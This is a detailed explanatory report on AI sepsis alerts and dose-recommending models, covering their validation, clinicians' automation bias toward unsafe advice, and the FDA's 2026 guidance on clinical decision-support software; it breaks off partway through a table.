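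University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In tests outside the company, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. So neither the Michigan result nor the company's fact sheet is a reliable guide to how the model performed elsewhere.

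### When the score reflects the doctor's suspicion

A sepsis model can look accurate because its inputs include what doctors do when they already suspect sepsis. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at 10:00 and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood. The antibiotics are one of the model's inputs, so the score rises at 10:15 and sets off an alert. At 14:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who compares the time of the alert with the time of onset would credit the model with nearly four hours' warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert.

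Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested this in 2024 by cutting off the data at earlier and earlier points in the patient's stay. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the Epic model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time with all the data, 63% with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only data from before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages appear to be AUCs, in which case 53% is barely better than chance.

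The article concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion instead of the patient's physiology. That is a little too strong, because some patients give few signs of sepsis before a doctor acts, and any model would do worse if tested only on early data. But an alert is useful mainly before a doctor acts, so a hospital that buys a sepsis model should ask how well it works before the first blood culture or antibiotic order.

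### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different method, gradient-boosted trees, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can also train it on their own patients' data. Epic said that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

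Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each system, they found the score at which the model identified 60% of patients with sepsis.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score needed | Positive predictive value | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
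|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The second version is clearly better than the first, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% in the same study. It also depends less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used in sepsis), its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the patients the model correctly identified, its score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors placed any such order.

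The model still produces many false alerts. The last column counts repeated alerts for the same patient. A hospital could reduce these by silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate.

Each hospital also has to set its own threshold. At a score of 14, the model missed 40% of Michigan's patients with sepsis, and it would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37. The model seems to work best where more patients develop sepsis before reaching hospital, as at Emory and MetroHealth, and less well with complicated patients who develop it on the ward.

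The 60% sensitivity is somewhat overstated. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

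The definition of sepsis could also favour the model, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A false alert that prompted a doctor to order both could therefore count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not test whether the model saved lives.

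### TREWS and the patients whose alerts were answered quickly

The evidence of benefit is better known for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model from Johns Hopkins University. Its developers worked with nurses and intensive care doctors to fit the alerts into their routine. A clinician who receives an alert evaluates the patient and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis.

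Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the rest, after adjustment for differences between the two groups (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). This is a relative reduction of 18.7%. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a larger difference, 4.5 points, among patients whom the system had also flagged as high risk. Several of the researchers disclosed financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

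*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this a trial, but nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or a slow response. How quickly clinicians responded depended on the patient, the ward and the hour. A doctor is likely to confirm sepsis quickly in a patient with a high fever and an infected wound, and more slowly in one whose breathlessness might come from heart failure. The second patient may be more likely to die, however soon the doctor responds. Quick responses may also be more common on well-staffed wards, where the rest of the care is better too.

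An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% die, while another 1,000 have sepsis that is hard to recognise and 20% die. Doctors respond quickly to 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the hard-to-recognise ones, and the speed of the response does not affect survival.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick response | 1,200 | 160 | 13.3% |
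| Slow response | 800 | 140 | 17.5% |

The death rate is 4.2 percentage points lower after a quick response, even though responding quickly prevented no deaths. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences, such as age and blood pressure, but not for what the doctor noticed at the bedside. If doctors instead hurry to the sickest patients, the comparison will understate the benefit of a quick response.

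The TREWS study also compared two groups that both had alerts. It supports the view that alerts work better when clinicians respond to them, but it can't show how many patients would have died in the same hospitals without the system.

### COMPOSER at two emergency departments

The University of California, San Diego, compared periods with and without alerts from COMPOSER, a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis in the next four hours. COMPOSER is a deep neural network, which combines its inputs through many layers of learned weights. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* that the model marks a case as indeterminate and gives no alert if the patient's data look too different from its training data, because of a typing error or a rare condition. Its developers have reported that this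 reduces false alarms by 75%, but a patient with an unusual form of sepsis may get no warning.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before COMPOSER's introduction with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The alerts went to nurses, who each received fewer than two a month. Nurses closed about 6% of the alerts without responding, and they answered more than half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

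After COMPOSER was introduced, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% would have died without it, so they credit it with a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives saved in five months. But the death rate before the introduction was 10.3%, so more than half of the reported benefit comes from a statistical forecast that the rate would have risen. The fall from 10.3% to 9.5% could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

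There are other reasons for caution:

- Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.
- Both departments used COMPOSER at the same time, so there was no comparison group from the same months.
- Staff may have paid more attention to sepsis because the alert was new, and five months is too short to tell whether that would last.
- The study did not follow patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they did not need.

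The definition of sepsis could also have lowered the average death rate. COMPOSER may have led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for patients with milder infections, who would then have counted as sepsis cases. The number of sepsis patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, but this could reflect the season or busier departments, and the patients' illness was about as severe at onset in both periods.

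Patients also received antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would call a doctor, and Boussina and colleagues suggest this may explain the fall in deaths. This comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS one, because nurses are more likely to call a doctor about a patient who is obviously ill. The team has since added a language model for cases where COMPOSER's score is uncertain. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that the model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including heart attack and other conditions that can look like sepsis.

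### The Saudi trial of a simple rule

The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from an alert based on a fixed rule, not AI. Arabi and colleagues tested it at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. The alert used the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a bedside score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

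In this stepped-wedge trial, all 45 wards began with the alert running silently, so the computer recorded each alert but staff did not see it. The researchers then made it visible on five more wards at a time, in random order, until staff on every ward could see it. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* sets the interval between steps at two months. This design lets researchers compare wards with and without the visible alert during the same months, and compare each ward before and after the change.

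The trial included 60,055 patients. Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts, according to Solomon's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). Patients with a visible alert were also more likely to have a lactate test and to receive fluids into a vein, according to HealthDay's article of the same title (2024). An alert could plausibly help by prompting this testing and treatment.

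The trial avoided two of the problems in the American studies. The researchers randomized when each ward got the alert. They also counted deaths among all patients on the wards, not only those diagnosed with sepsis, so extra diagnoses of mild sepsis could not have improved the mortality result.

The main weakness is timing. In a stepped-wedge trial, patients without the alert come mostly from the early months and patients with it mostly from the later ones. Covid-19 arrived in between, and the hospitals turned some wards over to Covid patients. The planned analysis allowed for changes over time, but it may not have removed the whole effect of the pandemic. Staff also knew when the alert was visible and may have watched all their patients more closely as a result.

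Earlier trials were too small to show whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths. By June 2024, seven randomised trials had included 3,409 patients with sepsis. In the pooled results, the odds of death with alerts were 0.84 times those without, but the confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.18. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found a similar reduction in deaths across 18 studies, with a risk ratio of 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91). Its estimate is more precise, but non-randomised studies, such as the COMPOSER study, are more open to bias.

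Learned models have less support from randomised trials. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial at one centre in Thailand in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. Faster antibiotics should help some patients, but this result does not show that the alert reduced deaths. A trial that assigned some wards to a learned model and others to the simple Saudi rule would show whether the extra complexity is worthwhile.

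### The surge in alerts during Covid-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the Epic model's alerts because nurses complained of too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked this complaint in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counting at most one alert per patient per day at 24 hospitals in four health systems.

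| Time from first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Sepsis alerts rose by 43% from three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The model, which Epic had built before the disease existed, had not changed. Patients with severe Covid-19 can have the fever, fast breathing and abnormal blood tests that raise a sepsis score.

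This is a likely example of drift, but the study doesn't prove that the model became less accurate, because nobody checked which alerts were correct. Hospitals had also cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may have needed attention. Even a correct alert could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly around bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not treat a virus.

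Pausing the alerts relieved the nurses but also removed the warning for patients with bacterial sepsis. A hospital could detect such a change sooner, without reviewing individual cases, by tracking the share of its patients with an alert. If the 24 hospitals had agreed to investigate whenever that share rose by half, they would have started investigating two weeks after their first Covid-19 cases.

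## Dose recommendations for septic shock and doctors' response to bad advice

Besides sepsis alerts, researchers have built models that recommend doses, mainly for septic shock, in which sepsis drives blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors treat it with fluid into a vein and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can kill, but between those extremes nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient. Doctors therefore have no known correct dose to compare a recommendation with.

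### How the AI Clinician learned doses

The best-known of these models, the AI Clinician, is decision support for choosing doses of fluid and vasopressor. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describe how they built it with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest reward over time. The program did not experiment on patients. It learned from the records of 13,666 intensive care admissions with sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital, in five steps:

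1. It cuts up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks, each with 48 items such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. It then sorts similar blocks into 750 groups, called states.
2. It divides the doses into five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions.
3. It counts how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, and ignores moves that occurred fewer than five times.
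4. It assigns a reward of 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and a penalty of 100 if not.
5. It picks, for each state, the action with the highest expected reward.

The expected reward, or value, of an action *a* in a state *s* is:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [*R*(*s*′) + 0.99 × *V*(*s*′)]

*P* is the share of past patients who moved to the next state *s*′ after that action, *R* is any reward on arriving there, and *V* is the value of being there. The 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose that after a certain dose, 70% of patients moved to a state worth 80 and 30% to a state worth 20. The dose is then worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), or about 61. If every other dose is worth less, the program recommends this one.

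Komorowski and colleagues tested the finished model on the records of 79,073 admissions at other US hospitals. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given, and patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. The estimated value was 84.5 for the AI's doses and 56.9 for the doctors'.

A value of 84.5 implies that about 92% of patients would survive, and the figure is higher once the small discount for later rewards is included. About 84% of these patients actually left hospital alive. If that estimate is right, the AI's doses would have cut deaths by at least half. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, cites a similar estimate, a fall in mortality from around 13% to around 5%. Komorowski and colleagues themselves point out that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the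 previous 10 to 15 years had all failed. Such a large benefit from a different mix of two old drugs would therefore be surprising.

### Why old records can mislead

In an invented example, the program puts 2,000 patients in the same state because their recorded measurements are alike. Doctors at the bedside see that half of them look much sicker, with cold, mottled skin that nobody records. A higher vasopressor dose would cut deaths by a fifth in each half. The doctors give it mostly to the sicker-looking patients.

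| | Higher dose: patients | Higher dose: deaths | Lower dose: patients | Lower dose: deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Looks stable | 200 | 16 (8%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Looks very ill | 800 | 256 (32%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 272 (27%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

The program has only the data in the bottom row. It gives the higher dose a value of about 46 and the lower dose a value of 68, so it recommends the lower dose for everyone. If doctors followed that advice, 500 of the 2,000 patients would die, compared with 400 if everyone received the higher dose.

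This bias can't explain the real AI Clinician's advice, because the system recommended more vasopressor, not less. But other unrecorded facts can bias the advice toward higher doses. For example, doctors may decide not to start vasopressors in a dying patient, which makes a low dose look deadly. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn, but their rule identified only those who had received a vasopressor, had it stopped and died within a day. Dying patients who never received one stayed in the data.

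In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (2026), the AI Clinician's first author, Komorowski, warns with Rincon and colleagues that outcomes in old records partly reflect doctors' earlier decisions. They add that records which treat every case of sepsis as reversible can bias a model towards more aggressive treatment.

Old records are also a weak test of the finished model, because the AI did not guide those patients' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues therefore gave more weight to patients whose doctors had happened to choose the doses the AI would have chosen. If a doctor matched the AI at random half the time, only about one patient in 262,000 would match on all 18 choices over 72 hours. The researchers kept patients whose doctors had chosen differently in the calculation by assuming that the AI would choose a different dose 1% of the time, but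 a few patients with large weights can still dominate the estimate.

They also reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the AI recommended. A useless model could produce a similar pattern, because a patient on a very high dose of vasopressor is usually close to death, and almost any model would recommend a much lower dose.

Jeter (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged the work within months and complained that medical AI research faced relatively little oversight. The AI Clinician's developers published more details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). These details make the method easier to criticise, but finding out what happens to patients who receive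 the AI's doses requires a trial.

### When to start vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when to start vasopressin. Most patients in shock first receive norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. Doctors sometimes add vasopressin as a second one, but no trial has established when they should. The researchers trained a reinforcement learning model on data from 3,608 patients in five Californian hospitals to recommend each hour whether to start it. With only two options, the model has far fewer ways to go wrong than one that chooses among 25 dose combinations.

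The researchers then applied the model to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin earlier and while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. When the doctors' action matched the model's recommendation, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 0.81 times as high as when it did not (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

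The study checked for hidden differences between patients more thoroughly than the AI Clinician paper had. One check produced an E-value of 1.46. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, explains that an E-value measures how sensitive a result is to factors missing from the data. Here, an unrecorded factor could account for the whole association if it made matching treatment 1.46 times as likely and reduced the risk of death to the same degree. A factor in intensive care could easily have effects that large. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors had dealt with it, for instance by draining an abscess, and either could matter that much.

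The result also depended on the researchers' choices. It lost statistical significance when they used two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, gave every part of the reward equal weight, or discounted later rewards more heavily. At the largest group of hospitals, adding information about the hospital and unit changed the odds ratio to 0.87 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.01).

The CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* claims more than the study can support. In the article, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The study does give a good reason to run a trial of earlier vasopressin, which would not need the model.

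### Whether anyone has tested these models at the bedside

The AI Clinician has made some progress towards use in patient care. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* sets out a two-stage plan for British hospitals. In the first stage, the software would run in "shadow mode", without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty. In the second, clinicians would see the recommendations. According to Imperial College London's trial registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, off-duty doctors assessed the software's advice on batches of patient data during the shadow stage.

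The registry entry describes the next study, in which the AI Clinician would run in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. The plan was to enrol 64 participants, including doctors and patients, and to test whether the system was workable, not whether it saved lives. Imperial College London last updated the entry in February 2023. The study's status is "unknown", so the entry does not show whether it took place.

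Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their vasopressin model prospectively, and they call for randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that they plan to introduce it in real clinical settings. Zhang, Liang and colleagues also trained and tested their newer model for steroid doses entirely on records of past patients (*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, August 2026). None of these studies provides evidence from a randomised trial that patients with sepsis do better when a learned model recommends their doses.

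### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

If such a model reached the ward, the doctor would be the main safeguard against a dangerous dose. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested that safeguard with 38 intensive care doctors in London. About half of them had at least five years' experience in the field. Several of the researchers had also built the AI Clinician.

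Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor first chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. A screen then showed a recommendation, and the doctor could change the doses, ask for a senior doctor's opinion, and say whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers wrote all six recommendations themselves. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

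Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%), so about 13 of the 76 would have gone ahead. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice. This assumption is reasonable for an extreme dose, but no senior doctor took part at that point, and doctors had asked for help with 40% of patients before they saw any advice.

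Doctors on a real ward might catch fewer unsafe recommendations. The doctors in the study had no time pressure, knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively, and saw an unsafe recommendation in a third of cases. A doctor who sees one in 500 cases would probably be less alert. But on a real ward, a nurse or pharmacist might also notice the error and object.

A colleague can also persuade a doctor to accept unsafe advice. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind, and two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the advice to accepting it. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a hospital that gives junior doctors such a tool needs a senior doctor they can reach quickly.

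### Whether explanations help

An explanation could help a doctor detect a bad recommendation by giving the reason for it. For example, if the screen shows that the AI relied mainly on an old blood pressure reading, the doctor can discount the advice.

In the simulation, each recommendation came with four explanations, including a prediction of how the dose would change the risk of death and a list of the five most important measurements. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the gaze of the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses had worked. The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times per unsafe case and 704 times per safe one. Almost all of the difference came from the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones.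 That gap could be due to chance, but with so few doctors, the study could also have missed a real effect.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with more participants, in which 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 written cases. Some cases came with no advice, some with other doctors' doses, some with the AI Clinician's recommendation, and some with that recommendation and an explanation. The AI's advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same either way. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not predict how closely they followed the advice, so a hospital cannot rely on a satisfaction survey to tell whether explanations work.

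That study included no deliberately bad advice, so it measured influence but not safety. A larger American trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did include bad advice. It randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Participants had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

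| AI predictions shown | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 4.4 points higher (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower (7.2 to 15.5) |
| Biased model with explanations | 9.1 points lower (4.9 to 13.2) |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. The harm from the biased model was also much larger than the benefit from the standard one. Whether a hospital would lose overall depends on how often the model is wrong, but average accuracy could hide a group of patients whom the AI harms.

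### Wrong advice from a language model

Wrong advice from a language model may be harder to resist because it is written as a fluent argument. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three cases.

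Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors did worse than they would have alone. Part of the gap could come from losing good advice in three cases rather than from the effect of bad advice. Still, the training evidently did not remove the problem, since a doctor who ignored every wrong suggestion would have lost only the help of good advice.

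Whether doctors reject bad advice probably depends more on how obvious the error is than on the kind of AI. Nagendran and colleagues' 2023 paper cites an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. The London doctors did far better, but they faced extreme doses in their own specialty, while a wrong diagnosis of a rash can look reasonable to a generalist. In another experiment the paper cites, radiologists were also better than non-specialists at rejecting bad advice, but it still affected them.

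### Loss of skill after routine use

Doctors can reject bad advice only if they can still do the task themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that had started to use AI in some colonoscopies. The AI marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The researchers measured how often doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

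In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One explanation is that doctors had grown used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp and searched less carefully when it was off.

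The study does not prove this, because nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined with it. Workload could also have changed. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so the drop might reflect a habit of attention that would return after a few weeks without AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the results may not apply to trainees, who could fail to acquire the skill at all. A fall in spotting polyps also does not show that intensive care doctors would become worse at choosing doses. A hospital could test for that by turning the advice off for some patients and comparing the doctors' choices over time.

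### How many errors pass a reviewer

The number of wrong recommendations that reach patients depends on both the model and its reviewer. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 (5%) are wrong. The reviewer misses 40% of those errors, so 20 reach patients. The table also shows what happens if the model improves or the hospital adds a reviewer.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Model's errors | Share missed in review | Errors that reach patients |
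|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model, one reviewer | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Better model, equally careful reviewer | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Better model, reviewer who trusts it more | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Original model, two independent reviewers | 50 | 16% | 8 |
| Original model, second reviewer misses 75% of what the first missed | 50 | 30% | 15 |

A better model can thus lose much of its advantage if the reviewer becomes less careful. Reviewers can also reject good advice. If they rejected 29% of the 950 correct recommendations, the rate at which the London doctors rejected safe doses, 276 would be lost. In septic shock, some of those rejections could be sensible, because several doses may be acceptable.

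A hospital can't use its doctors' rate of agreement with the AI to calculate the share of AI errors they miss. Agreement is high when the model is good and also when the doctors have stopped checking, which is one reason the agreement between Doctronic and its physicians in Utah is hard to interpret. A hospital can measure that share directly by planting known errors, as these experiments did, and removing them before they reach a patient.

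### Deciding first, showing uncertainty and adding a reviewer

Asking doctors to decide before they see the advice should reduce automation bias, since they have their own answer to compare with the AI's. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study did this and still did not stop 17% of the unsafe recommendations. They also changed their doses in 46% of all cases after seeing the advice. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear how much deciding first helped, if at all. Deciding first also keeps doctors in practice, but it takes as long as an ordinary decision. It is therefore a reasonable rule for a few high-risk doses a day, but poorly suited to software that a hospital buys to save time.

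Showing the model's uncertainty could direct attention to the cases that need it. The recommendations in the 2023 dosing experiment had no ranges or confidence levels, and Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors might have followed them more closely if they had. Following advice more closely helps only when the advice is good. In the invented example, if half of the model's 50 errors are marked as uncertain, and the reviewer misses 10% of those and still misses 40% of the others, 12 or 13 errors reach patients instead of 20. But if the reviewer is reassured when a recommendation is unmarked, and so misses 70% of the unmarked errors, the total is back to 20. The AI Clinician's errors might well be unmarked, because a model's uncertainty estimate can't take account of a fact that nobody recorded.

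A second reviewer helps most when the two people work separately. A second doctor who sees both the AI's advice and the first doctor's approval may accept the same plausible error. The simulation supports giving junior doctors easy access to a senior doctor, but it did not test how often the senior doctor would catch what the junior had missed. For extreme doses, a hospital could use a hard limit like those in infusion pumps, which doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The second doctor could then review only doses that are within the limit but unusual for the patient.

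## United States rules and the hospital's own duties

US law relies heavily on clinicians to catch bad advice from software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if a health professional can check the reasons for its recommendations. The exemption can apply to software that follows fixed rules and to learned models.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The agency issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but companies use it to judge whether they need FDA permission to sell a product.

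### The four criteria

Software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals or patterns from equipment that measures the body, such as an ECG monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
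4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The line between medical information and a pattern is not always clear. The FDA treats one blood glucose result as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose sensor as a pattern. It also treats hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern, but generally not vital signs from separate clinical visits.

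To help clinicians independently review the basis for the software's advice, the FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for, list the data it uses, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also alert the clinician if patient data are missing or unexpected.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The biggest change is for software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the previous guidance, from 2022, this software was a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that such software still fails the criterion on recommendations. The FDA has only chosen not to regulate it and could change its mind.

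The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". One of the agency's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors can often reasonably choose between several antibiotics, so the FDA may intend to apply the condition loosely.

The FDA also dropped its statement that a risk score for a specific disease makes software a device. It now says it will not enforce the device rules for software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours, the rules would apply. The FDA does not say what time frame separates the two cases.

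Software that supports urgent decisions is still a device under the FDA's 2026 guidance. The FDA moved most references to urgency from its discussion of recommendations to its discussion of independent review, because it considers a clinician in a hurry unlikely to have time to check the software's reasons. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* corrects the common belief that the new wording exempts this software.

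The agency moved its discussion of automation bias to the same place, and argues that the bias increases when people must act quickly. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the FDA supports this concern with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer medical experiments, such as the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, support the concern.

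### How the criteria apply to hospital software

The table applies the criteria to software like that in the earlier cases. It has two rows for dose recommendations because the answer depends on urgency.

| Software | Main reason | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction alert | It compares the patient's drugs with published information, and the doctor can check the reason | Exempt |
| Sepsis score that alerts staff | It identifies a life-threatening condition and calls for a fast response | Device |
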